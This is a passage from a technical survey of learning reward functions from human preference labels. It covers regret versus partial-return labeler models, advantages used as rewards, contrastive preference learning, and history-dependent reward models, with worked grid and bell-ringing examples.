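The easiest intervention is to change the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices toward partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on agreement with regret (p = 0.69). Both wordings led to better learned rewards than the neutral question.

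The final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, which separated good decisions from good luck. Neither the question about decision-making nor a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly increased agreement with its target model. The new question was meant to favor the change in expected return, which counts luck, but it made the regret model fit the choices significantly better. The new question also improved the rewards learned with its intended model, while the decision-making question had mixed results. In the control group, the two models predicted 67.8% and 65.9% of choices, which is too close to tell whether people naturally judge decisions or outcomes.

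The significance tests in these experiments treat each choice as an independent observation, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. In every experiment except the first, each group's choices came from only nine or ten people, so the p-values overstate the certainty. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, and recruited replacements until each group had ten. The final groups may therefore differ in more than their training.

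In all four experiments without random outcomes, regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Three of those groups were new people recruited through another site, Prolific, and one of them judged the spaceship. But in these three groups, both clips in a pair started in the same state, so regret makes the same predictions as a bootstrapped return with correct values. Their choices therefore support the earlier study's finding that people consider where a clip ends, but cannot show whether people compare that with where it began.

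### What labelers expect of the agent

The value of the end state depends on what the agent does next. The models so far assume it acts optimally, but a labeler may expect otherwise. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a labeler who expects the car to swerve occasionally should prefer the inland road. The paper's model keeps the form of the regret model but replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the labeler expects the agent to follow.

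Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect choices using videos from a driving simulator, a richer setting than a grid. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake successfully, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which one showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analyzed 46 per group.

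People who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In about 65% of random pairings between these two groups, ignoring ties, the person who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. This analysis averages each person's answers first, so each person counts once, unlike in the analysis of the grid experiments.

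The analysis uses only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues regard this as quality control, but the videos may also have affected how confident people felt, in which case the filter would select different kinds of answers in each group. The crash video could also have made people more cautious about driving in general. However, people who saw that video wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4, which suggests that their beliefs about this particular car did change.

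Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to measure how a labeler's wrong beliefs about an agent's random moves affect the agent's average return. When an agent moved randomly half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the simulated labeler knew this and −8.5 if the labeler expected no random moves. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of four noise levels. At the other level, 10% random moves, the agent did better when the labeler expected none (3.1 against 1.5).

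These beliefs complicate collecting labels throughout training. As the agent improves, labelers who watch its clips may come to trust it more and start choosing the cliff road, even though their goal has not changed. A single reward function fitted to both old and new labels would then average over two sets of expectations. Dandekar and colleagues still recommend showing labelers the current agent's behavior, because accurate beliefs make the labels more useful for that agent.

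### Whether people add up steps

All the models that Knox and colleagues compared include the sum of rewards over the clip. Their results show that people respond to more than this sum, but they do not show that people add rewards step by step. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states the underlying assumption that a person judges each step independently and then adds up the judgments accurately, with equal weights.

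There are psychological reasons to doubt that labelers compare clips by their totals. The peak-end rule holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on people labeling their own emotions, cites evidence that this bias strongly influences labels given afterwards. Suppose one clip has penalties of 1, 1 and 4, and another has penalties of 3, 3 and 3. The first has the lower total, 6 against 9. But a person who averages the worst and last penalties gets 4 for the first clip and 3 for the second, and so prefers the second. If the penalty of 4 came first instead, the same person would get 2.5 for the first clip and prefer it, although its total would still be 6.

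The 2021 paper argues this point but doesn't demonstrate it experimentally. Its human experiments showed the two videos side by side, partly to reduce such effects. This removes any advantage for the video that a person watches last, but each video still has a beginning and an end. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds a related idea into a learning method for robots that people interrupt and correct. One version assumes that the perceived value of the robot's behavior declines steadily until the person steps in, and another assumes that it rises to a peak and then drops.

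Equal weighting over time is also doubtful because people do not usually discount the future exponentially, as Knox and colleagues point out. Knox and colleagues are skeptical of fixing a discount factor below 1 in advance, as Nayak and colleagues did in their off-road navigation study, which used a factor of 0.9 per step.

A direct test would ask labelers to compare two routes between the same cells with the same total cost, one crossing the brick early and the other late. Without discounting, partial return and regret both predict indifference, because the routes have the same sum, start and end. A consistent preference for one route would be evidence against both models. The delivery clips have only three moves each, which may be too few to reveal much, but Knox and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check whether labelers weight the first, second and third moves equally.

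### Measurement or instruction

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. They compare preference labels to survey answers, which always depend on the wording of the question. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system. On this view, no wording is neutral. The question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each labeler to decide what to compare, just as "Are you well off?" leaves people to decide whether to count savings. Asking about income before tax would make the second question easier to interpret, and people wouldn't consider that manipulation.

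This defense works when the labeler's goal can be expressed as a Markov reward and the designer knows how to use the labels. A labeler who reports only immediate rewards still provides enough information if the agent later plans ahead using those rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate labels for different preference models. The designer can learn from partial-return labels that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret labels that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

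Training labelers to compare clips by "score so far" fails when no Markov reward can express the goal. Suppose the labelers want an agent to ring a bell exactly once. To score a clip, they have to assign a value to each ring by itself, although for them a ring's value depends on whether the bell has already rung. If they choose a positive value, they will label two rings as better than one. The reward model will then fit their labels perfectly, and the agent will ring the bell twice. Without the training, no per-step reward would have fit their labels, and the designer could have noticed the problem.

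People follow rules they only partly agree with. In the training experiment, people taught to use partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 but followed it in about three quarters of their choices. With the spaceship, they rated their agreement at 4.8 and followed the rule 86% of the time. Agreement with the regret rule was much higher, at 6.3 and 6.6. High compliance therefore does not show that a rule captures what labelers want.

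Dandekar and colleagues judge interventions on labelers' beliefs by whether they are honest, so they treat showing a representative sample of the agent's behavior as calibration and hiding its failures as manipulation. That standard doesn't cover training labelers to compare clips, because a designer can teach partial return honestly and still fail to capture the goal. Asking labelers for reasons is less intrusive than training them. Nayak and colleagues had labelers explain their choices, and an explanation such as "the bell had already rung" would identify the fact missing from the state.

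A designer who wants to train labelers can first record how they choose without guidance. The training experiment included six pairs that people compared this way before it introduced the rule. Suppose those pairs offered the same choice after different histories. If people's preferences reversed depending on the history, but stopped doing so after training, the training would have hidden part of the goal.

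## What happens when regret-based labels are read as partial returns

Partial return predicts people's choices poorly, yet systems that assume it have learned to do backflips, play Atari games and fly quadrotors in loops. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues try to explain this by asking what a designer gets by fitting a reward function under the partial-return model when the labelers judged by regret.

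When regret-based labels are read as partial returns, the fitted scores are optimal advantages, up to a constant, but the designer uses them as rewards in a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which sums them over whole trajectories. This looks like double counting, because an advantage already accounts for future rewards.

### Exact advantages are harmless as rewards

In the six-cell grid, where the best route from A to C is the detour around the brick cell B, the optimal advantages without discounting are:

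| From | Advantage of each move |
|---|---|
| A | to D: 0; to B: −1 |
| B | to C: 0; to E: −2; to A: −4 |
| D | to E: 0; to A: −2 |
| E | to F: 0; to D: −2; to B: −3 |
| F | to C: 0; to E: −2 |

Suppose an agent receives these numbers as rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that its optimal policies are the same as under the original reward:

1. No advantage is above zero, so no trajectory can have a return above zero.
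2. Every state has an action with an advantage of zero. An agent that always takes such an action gets a return of exactly zero, so the optimal value of every state under the new reward is zero.
3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is A\*(s, a) + γ · 0 = A\*(s, a). The best actions are therefore those with an advantage of zero, and these are the optimal actions under the original reward.

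The discount factor drops out in the last step, so the designer no longer has to guess it. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 1.5 one step later, taking the 1 has an advantage of −0.35 for a labeler with a discount factor of 0.9, and waiting has an advantage of 0. An agent trained on these advantages will wait, whatever discount factor the designer chooses.

Using advantages as rewards also makes learning easier. Under the original reward, moving from D to E and moving from D back to A both earn −1, so the agent must explore further to learn which is better. With advantages, the moves earn 0 and −2, and the agent can identify the right move from the next reward alone. This is an extreme case of reward shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analyzed in 1999. They showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies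 unchanged for any function Φ of the state, and noted that the optimal value V\* is an especially good choice. With Φ = V\*, the shaped reward is r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), whose expected value is the optimal advantage.

Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. On 100 random grids, it learned fastest from the exact advantages, next fastest from advantages fitted to 100,000 error-free labels, and slowest from the true reward (p < 0.00003 for each comparison). However, they had tuned the algorithm's settings on fitted advantages, which may partly explain why it learned faster from those than from the true reward.

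### A constant that the labels do not fix

The proof requires the highest score in every state to be exactly zero. Fitted scores rarely meet this condition, partly because labels on clips of equal length leave open a constant c in every score. In the grid, c has these effects:

| c | Straight route (−1 + 2c) | Detour (4c) | One round D→E→D (−2 + 2c) | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | crosses the brick |
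| 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | takes the detour |
| 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | circles forever |

A constant below −0.5 penalizes each step so heavily that the agent takes the shorter route to end the episode sooner. If the constant is above 1, the agent can increase its return by circling, so it never reaches the goal.

A harmful constant can arise even with perfect labels. Suppose the fit starts with a score of zero for each of the twelve moves, uses ordinary gradient descent and compares single moves. Each label raises the score of one move and lowers the score of another by the same amount, so the average score stays at zero. The true advantages average −1.33, so with enough labels the fit settles at c = 1.33, and each round between D and E earns about 0.67.

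The remedy is to continue some clips past the end of the episode, with the reward fixed at 0 for each further step, as Knox and colleagues had suggested for labels based on partial return. A labeler who judges by regret is indifferent between D→E→F and a clip that moves from F to C and then waits there for one step, because both contain only optimal decisions. The clips' fitted totals are 2c and c, respectively, so predicting a 50/50 split requires c = 0.

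Knox and colleagues tried this on 30 random grids, using three-move clips that a program labeled by regret. Including the extra steps moved the highest score in each state closer to zero (p < 10⁻⁷ for every training set size), though not all the way. Agents trained on the scores as rewards did poorly without the extra steps. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Knox and colleagues therefore find that when episodes vary in length, the mistaken assumption works only with this change to the data, which they call uncommon. They suspect that its failure without the change partly explains why so many designers, including Christiano and colleagues, give all episodes the same length.

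### Loops decide which method does better

A simpler way to use advantages is to take the action with the highest score in each state. This needs no reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change which action is chosen. Knox and colleagues compared this greedy method with training on the scores as rewards, using 90 grids of at most ten cells. On a third of the grids, the best behavior was to keep moving forever. They varied the number of labels (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two moves) and whether the labels contained errors, for a total of 1,080 runs.

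They predicted the differences from the best loop, meaning the path back to its own starting state with the highest total score. If that total is positive, a trained agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop, so it never ends the episode. If the total is negative, going around forever costs an unlimited amount, so the agent ends the episode. Training should therefore do worse than the greedy method when it pushes the agent the wrong way, and may do better when it pushes the agent the right way. (The paper's summary table names the opposite winners, which contradicts its own explanation and is probably a slip.)

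The two methods performed differently in only 75 of the 1,080 runs, and 73 of those went as predicted. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. The prediction's accuracy is not surprising, because it follows almost directly from the arithmetic of undiscounted returns and originally came from an analysis of 90 small grids. The share of runs in which the methods differed, about 7%, is more informative, but it may not hold for larger tasks.

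Training can also correct for errors in the scores. Suppose the estimates at D are −0.1 for moving to A and −0.3 for moving to E, while moving from A to D correctly scores 0. A greedy agent moves back and forth between A and D forever. A trained agent would lose 0.1 on each round, so it does better to take the −0.3 once and leave through E. But if the fit had added 0.2 to every score, each round would earn 0.3, and the trained agent would also loop forever. Knox and colleagues do not know what determines whether the best loop in a given fit has a positive or negative total score, so a designer cannot count on the bias being helpful.

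A designer could make the proof's condition hold by subtracting the highest score in each state from all scores in that state. On the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it ruins the scores if labelers judge by partial return. The fitted scores would then be the rewards, and both moves at D would score −1. After the subtraction, both would score 0, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. The greedy method fails here too, because it compares only these tied scores.

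The greedy method also copes less well with changes in the environment. If someone blocks the passage between E and F, a greedy agent walks from A to D to E and then moves back and forth between D and E, because returning to D (−2) scores higher than crossing the brick (−3). An agent retrained on the same scores compares whole routes and goes from A through B to C, which is now the best route under the original reward.

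### Contrastive preference learning

Picking the highest-scoring action is easy with four moves but hard for a robot arm with continuous controls. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the search by fitting the policy itself to the labels. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number α. The optimal policy then takes each action with probability exp(A\*(s, a)/α), so

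A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

The regret model scores a clip by its summed advantages, which this equation turns into summed log-probabilities:

S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The loss for a pair is the usual one, with S⁺ for the clip the labeler chose and S⁻ for the other:

loss = −log [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))].

With α = 1 and no discounting, exp(S) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in the clip. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 in the chosen clip and 0.2 and 0.5 in the rejected one, the products are 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Training raises the probabilities of actions in chosen clips relative to those in rejected ones, without a reward model or a separate reinforcement learning stage.

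This also removes the arbitrary constant, because adding c to every advantage would multiply all probabilities by exp(c/α), and they would no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the optimal policy, given unlimited labels from people who judge by regret in this sense. The designer must still know how much labelers discount later steps.

Limited labels create a different ambiguity. Suppose a state has three actions, and labelers compare only the first two and prefer each one half the time. Policies with action probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have the same loss, although the second mostly takes an action that no labeler has seen. Hejna and colleagues multiply S⁻ by a factor λ between 0 and 1 to favor policies that give high probability to actions in the data. With λ = 0.5, the losses become 0.88 and 1.43.

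The experiments compared contrastive preference learning with P-IQL, which fits a reward under the partial-return model and then trains a policy on recorded data. The tasks involved controlling a simulated robot arm, and a program labeled 64-step clips by regret, so P-IQL was using estimated advantages as rewards. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of six tasks when the policy received exact positions, and about equally well on most tasks when the policy received images. In the image experiments, it also trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters.

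The results with human labels were mixed. On simulated walking robots, with 100 or 500 labels per data set, contrastive preference learning scored 109 and P-IQL scored 89 on one data set, but on another they scored 48 and 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second data set did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

The main criticism since then, made in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025), is that the optimal advantage evaluates each action as if optimal behavior followed, even when the clip comes from a poor policy. Suppose one state is better for an expert and another is better for a beginner. Labels on the expert's and beginner's clips then seem to contradict each other, and a learner that assumes an expert produced every clip will mistake the difference in skill for randomness in the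 environment. The paper's method records which policy produced each clip and penalizes the clip according to how far that policy would later deviate from the optimal one.

Cho and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on the same six robot-arm tasks, and it did worse than P-IQL in 23 of 24 combinations of task and data set. Their own method beat P-IQL in 14 of the 24. All methods received the same regret-based labels, which Cho and colleagues say may be noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues. Starting from the right preference model therefore does not guarantee a better policy, and treating advantages as rewards can work better in practice.

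In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to text. They also note that with limited data, adding a constant to the rewards can affect learning even if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A large constant keeps the policy close to behavior in the data, while a small one may lead it to take unfamiliar actions.

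Researchers still build on the original method. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents it as a way to avoid both reward learning and reinforcement learning. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) used a variant to learn skills from people who have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. They compared it with a version that fits rewards, giving each version simulated labels that matched its assumption. Averaged over six environments, the two versions reached 92% and 93% of the task performance of a method that knew the true safety rule, and committed 2% and 3% as many safety violations as an agent that ignored safety.

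### Why this does not make partial return safe

A designer who assumes partial return can succeed whether people choose by partial return or by regret. If labelers judge by partial return, the fitted function is a reward, and if they judge by regret, it is close to a shaped reward with the same optimal policies, provided that something fixes the constant. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial-return model succeeds even though it describes people badly. The greedy method and contrastive preference learning are less flexible because they never plan ahead, so they depend on labels that already account for the future.

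The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The study's labels all came from a program that followed the regret model exactly, and its tasks were all grids. In the delivery experiment, people gave the start of a clip only about half the weight that the regret model requires, so a function fitted to human labels is probably not exactly an advantage function.

Knox and colleagues also explicitly reject the conclusion that designers can blindly trust the partial-return model. They often found an arbitrary bias toward or against ending episodes, even with clips that continue past the end of an episode. They add that the misreading confuses people who inspect the fitted function. In the grid, entering D scores 0 from A but −2 from E. Someone who reads these numbers as rewards might conclude that the labeler dislikes moving left, when the labeler only wants the agent to reach the goal in few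 steps.

None of this helps if no Markov reward can express the goal, because the proof starts from the optimal advantages of a Markov reward. For example, if a labeler wants a bell rung exactly once, the advantage of ringing it depends on whether it has already rung, so no per-step score can equal that advantage.

Fitting still produces scores that can satisfy every formal condition in the proof. In the earlier example where most comparisons included a clip with two rings, ringing scores 1.1 below waiting at both steps. Subtracting the highest score in each state leaves 0 for waiting and −1.1 for ringing. The theorem then correctly implies that training on these scores and acting greedily on them lead to the same policy, which never rings.

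Contrastive preference learning fails on the same labels. With α = 1 and no discounting, the best-fitting policy that sees only the current step rings with probability ¼ at each step, so it is less likely to ring exactly once than an agent that tosses a coin each time. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, but here that reward function cannot express what the labelers want.

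## Reward models that take history into account

The bell agent's state leaves out whether the bell has already rung, and a designer who knows this can add it. The problem is harder when nobody knows which fact is missing, because the reward model then has to learn from the labels what information about the past to keep.

### One remembered bit

Suppose the state is a single bit, which is 0 until the first ring and 1 from then on. It doesn't even include the clock. Four rewards then express the goal of ringing exactly once in two steps:

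| Bit | Ring | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not yet rung) | +1 | 0 |
| 1 (has rung) | −1 | 0 |

One ring and one wait give a total reward of 1 in either order. Two rings give 1 − 1 = 0, and two waits also give 0. The four rewards now separate the situations in which labelers answer differently, and a Bradley–Terry model can match all their choices. The version with a clock and no memory also had four rewards, so the improvement doesn't come from having more numbers to adjust.

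The agent may not need to see the bit, even though the reward depends on it. An agent that sees only a clock can ring the bell at step 1, wait at step 2 and succeed every time. But if the button is faulty and rings the bell only half the time, that agent succeeds in at most 50% of its runs, whatever its policy. An agent that sees the bit can press once, press again only if the bell didn't ring, and succeed in 75% of its runs. A designer who adds memory to the reward model therefore often has to give it to the policy as well.

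### Learning the memory from scored trajectories

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let a network find the missing facts. They assume a memory vector h that starts at a fixed value and changes at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ), return = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

In the bell task, h would be the bit and δ the rule that sets it to 1 after a ring. Fitting the model means learning R, δ and the starting value of h together. The training data are whole trajectories, each labeled with its total return, so labelers would have to score trajectories instead of comparing them. This matches multiple-instance learning, in which each bag of items has a single label but the model must score each item.

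The memory is an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps from one step to the next. Early and colleagues tried three ways of computing rewards from it. The first network predicts the return so far and uses the difference between successive predictions as the reward. The second predicts each reward directly from the memory and adds them up. The third does the same but also feeds the current state and action into the reward prediction, so the memory only has to store the past. The baseline is a network that predicts each step's reward without memory.

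In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a plane and its state is only its position. A treasure zone costs 1 per step until step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards (Timer), moves back and forth (Moving), pays only after the agent has fetched a key (Key), or pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone (Charger). In the fifth task, a lunar lander must land, stay for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Mean squared errors on three of the tasks were:

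| Model | Return: Timer | Return: Key | Return: Charger | Reward: Timer | Reward: Key | Reward: Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 0.217 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Differences of predicted returns | 3.15 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 101.8 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Summed rewards | 7.31 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.263 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Summed rewards, direct input | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

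Memory makes the predicted returns much more accurate, but the rewards for single steps can still be wrong. On Timer, the model that takes differences predicts returns far better than the baseline, while its error on single rewards is more than 400 times as large. Many ways of dividing a total among the steps fit the same label, and a model with memory can use more of them, since it can give the reward for an event when it happens, at the end, or at any time in between. The division makes no difference to an agent that maximizes the undiscounted total over whole episodes, but it can change what the agent learns if rewards are discounted or the totals contain errors.

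During policy training, the agent receives the memory vector along with its ordinary state. Even with the true reward, agents trained without the memory did poorly. The model with direct input produced the best agents, and only its agents reliably learned to hover in the lander task. On that task and on Timer, they did better than agents given the true reward and the true memory. Early and colleagues suspect that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use.

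A program, rather than a person, labeled the trajectories in these experiments with their exact returns. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two would suffice. They did test the effect of noise by swapping labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the memoryless one with clean labels.

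They also point out that h can stand for either a fact about the world that the state omits or something in the labeler, such as a mood or the peak-end bias. A model that learns such a bias fits the labels well, but an agent trained on it would learn to make the ending look good.

### A weighted sum of history-dependent rewards

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learn from comparisons, and from human ones. Their model gives a segment of H steps the score

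S = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ,

and applies the usual logistic curve to the difference between two scores. The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including what comes after t, so that a fall near the end can count for more than the walking before it. Both come from a transformer, a network that computes each step's representation by drawing on the other steps. With equal weights and rewards that ignore the past, the score reduces to the standard one.

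The weights always add up to 1, so S is a weighted average. Adding a constant c to every reward therefore adds c to every score, regardless of the segment's length. As a result, comparing segments of different lengths cannot determine the constant, as it does when rewards are summed.

Policy training then drops the weights. The agent receives r̂ₜ at each step and maximizes the plain sum, which can rank behavior differently from the weighted score fitted to the labels. Suppose two-step clips have weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A clip with rewards of 3 and 0 has a weighted score of 0.6 and a sum of 3, while a clip with rewards of 0 and 2 has a higher weighted score of 1.6 but a lower sum of 2. Kim and colleagues mention using the weights in policy training as future work.

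The memory also reaches back only H steps, the length of a labeled clip. If an agent fetched the key before the clip began, that information is unavailable to both the labeler and the model. Early and colleagues avoid this by labeling entire episodes, but then they have only one number for each episode of up to 500 steps.

The authors of the Preference Transformer labeled the clips themselves, between 100 and 1,000 pairs per data set. They compared their model with a per-step reward and with an LSTM reward whose steps all count equally, then trained policies on recorded data. Average scores over eight runs were:

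| Tasks | True task reward | Per-step | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The maze results are impressive. The gain for hopping and walking is less general than it looks, because a single data set accounts for 18 of the 21 points. On the robot arm, the difference from the per-step reward is small. Memory alone can't explain the gains, because the LSTM also has a memory, yet it hardly improved on the per-step reward in the maze and did worse on the robot arm.

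### Goals with memory, or judgments that look ahead

The scores in this table measure each benchmark's own task reward, which is Markov. Agents trained directly on that reward had the highest average score in all three groups, using policies that took only the current state as input. These tasks therefore do not need a history-dependent reward, so the gains must come from how people judged the clips or from how easily the policy learned.

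Some of the gain comes from easier learning. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with labels from a program that always picks the segment with the higher sum of task rewards. The Preference Transformer did well on these labels too, although they don't depend on history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model find a better-shaped reward.

With human labels, the per-step and LSTM rewards fell further behind. The paper attributes this to people's labels reflecting the robot's heading, which the program's labels don't. But heading matters because of where it leads, so a labeler who rewards it may only be anticipating where the robot will end up. In the paper's maze example, the learned reward rises as the robot approaches the goal, as a value function would.

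A model with memory would have no benefit if preferences followed exact regret, since the optimal advantage is a per-step function. It would help if they followed the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, which no per-step reward can reproduce. A model with memory can reproduce it by assigning r + V(s′) to the first step of a clip and r + V(s′) − V(s) to every later step. The intermediate values cancel, and the total is Σr + V(sₙ). The only history required is whether a step is the first in the clip.

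In Knox and colleagues' delivery experiment, the fitted weights were 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value. A per-step reward can account for weights of 0.53 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value, but only a model with memory can account for the remaining 0.41 on the end value. A model with memory could therefore predict these people's choices better, even though their goal was Markov.

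The best evidence that a history-based reward model can teach a goal requiring memory comes from Kim and colleagues. They used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump, which an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn. Counting flips within a jump plausibly requires memory. But this is only one behavior, and the per-step model also did worse than theirs on a hopping task that needs no memory, so memory may not explain the difference.

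An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the delivery task. One group of labelers would learn the original reward. Another would learn that reaching the destination earns a reward only if the van has picked up a parcel, and the state given to the reward models would not show whether it has. Both groups would compare clips of equal length with the same start cell and the same end cell. For the first group, the start and end values cancel, so a per-step reward can fit the choices whether people judge by partial return, regret or bootstrapped return. If the model with memory still predicts the first group's choices better, that advantage does not come from the goal. An advantage only in the second group would show that the model had learned about the parcel.

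Labels from a program that follows the original reward would show how much of any difference comes from the network itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues already learned rewards from each group's labels under both competing preference models, so such a comparison mostly requires a new task and one more model.

For a real task, nobody knows the goal in advance, so labels that depend on history could still reflect a bias. One check would be to show some labelers the earlier event and have others only read about it. If the parcel matters to the goal, it should affect both groups' labels. A distortion that comes from watching, such as the peak-end effect, should mostly disappear in the group that only read about the event.

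### What memory costs in data

A designer could avoid choosing what to remember by treating the entire history as the state. But with S states, A actions and H steps, there are about (SA)ᴴ histories. An agent will never see most of them, so it can't learn about each one separately.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025) ask how much of this difficulty is avoidable. In their setting, the agent sees the environment's state, which changes in a Markov way, but never sees the internal state of the person giving feedback, such as a reader's confidence that a text is leading to a point. The reward depends on both states. Feedback arrives at p of the H steps, either as a noisy rating of one run or as a comparison of two.

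Their algorithm POR-UCRL keeps a set of all the transition models and reward functions that are compatible with the data so far. It then runs the policy that would do best under the most favorable combination in the set, adds the new data and repeats. Kausik and colleagues measure its total shortfall from the best policy over T episodes. (Learning theorists call this regret as well, but it is not the regret of a segment.) Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

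(pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E d_C)) √T,

where the sum runs over the steps with feedback, and d_E and d_C measure how rich the class of possible reward functions is. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T. The first term covers learning how the environment behaves, and it would grow exponentially with H if the algorithm treated histories as states.

The second term can still be exponential. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock. If the lock has four dials of ten digits each and clicks after every correct digit, finding the combination takes at most 40 tries. If it clicks only when all four digits are right, finding the combination can take 10,000. They prove that with feedback only at the end, every algorithm's shortfall on such a lock is at least of order √(AᴴT). Feedback at every step removes the exponential term from the bound for GOLF, a different method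 that learns the values of histories directly, but not from the bound for POR-UCRL. Labelers who judge whole clips give feedback only at the end.

They also show that any method that returns a policy without memory can have a shortfall that grows in proportion to T, however much data it collects. An agent that maximizes how clearly one run beats the other will pair a good policy with a terrible one, since that produces the clearest wins. To avoid this, they run only policies that might still be optimal and choose the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

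These results all assume that the designer can write down a class of functions that contains the true reward and the true internal state. The guarantees apply to the number of episodes, not to computing time.

Memory also adds unknowns that labels must determine. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes preferences between plans after the same history from preferences across histories, such as between the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. If labelers only compare continuations of the same past, the labels leave a separate constant undetermined for each past. For the bell agent, such comparisons show that waiting is better after a ring and ringing is better after a wait, but they can't show whether to ring at step 1.

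### When the state itself is uncertain

In the cases so far, an observer could have recorded the missing fact. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers environments in which the agent receives only noisy observations of the true state. The method first learns a model of how the environment changes and produces observations. It uses that model to compute beliefs, meaning the probability of each state given the history, and then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to expected rewards under those beliefs.

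Suppose the agent presses the faulty button once and a microphone reports correctly 90% of the time whether the bell rang. After hearing a ring, the agent should believe with probability 0.9 that the bell has rung. If the rewards for ringing are μ before the first ring and −μ after it, pressing a button that now works reliably is worth 0.1μ − 0.9μ = −0.8μ. After silence, it is worth +0.8μ. If the learned model instead assumes that the microphone is right only 60% of the time, these values become −0.2μ and +0.2μ. When the true μ is 1, a fit to unlimited labels will give μ = 4, because the model's values then equal the true values of −0.8 and +0.8 that produced the observed choices. The fit is perfect, but the reward for ringing is four times too large relative to rewards that don't depend on the bell.

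The paper's main theorem describes this effect in general. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the fitted reward is at most

C₁ √(d/N) + C₂ √ε,

where N is the number of comparisons, d the number of reward parameters and ε the average error of the beliefs. More labels shrink only the first term. Once N is well above 1/ε, up to constants, a designer gains more from improving the model of the environment. The bound says little about the actual size of the error, because the constants grow exponentially with the length of the clips. For ten-step clips with rewards between −1 and 1, they include a factor of nearly 500 million.

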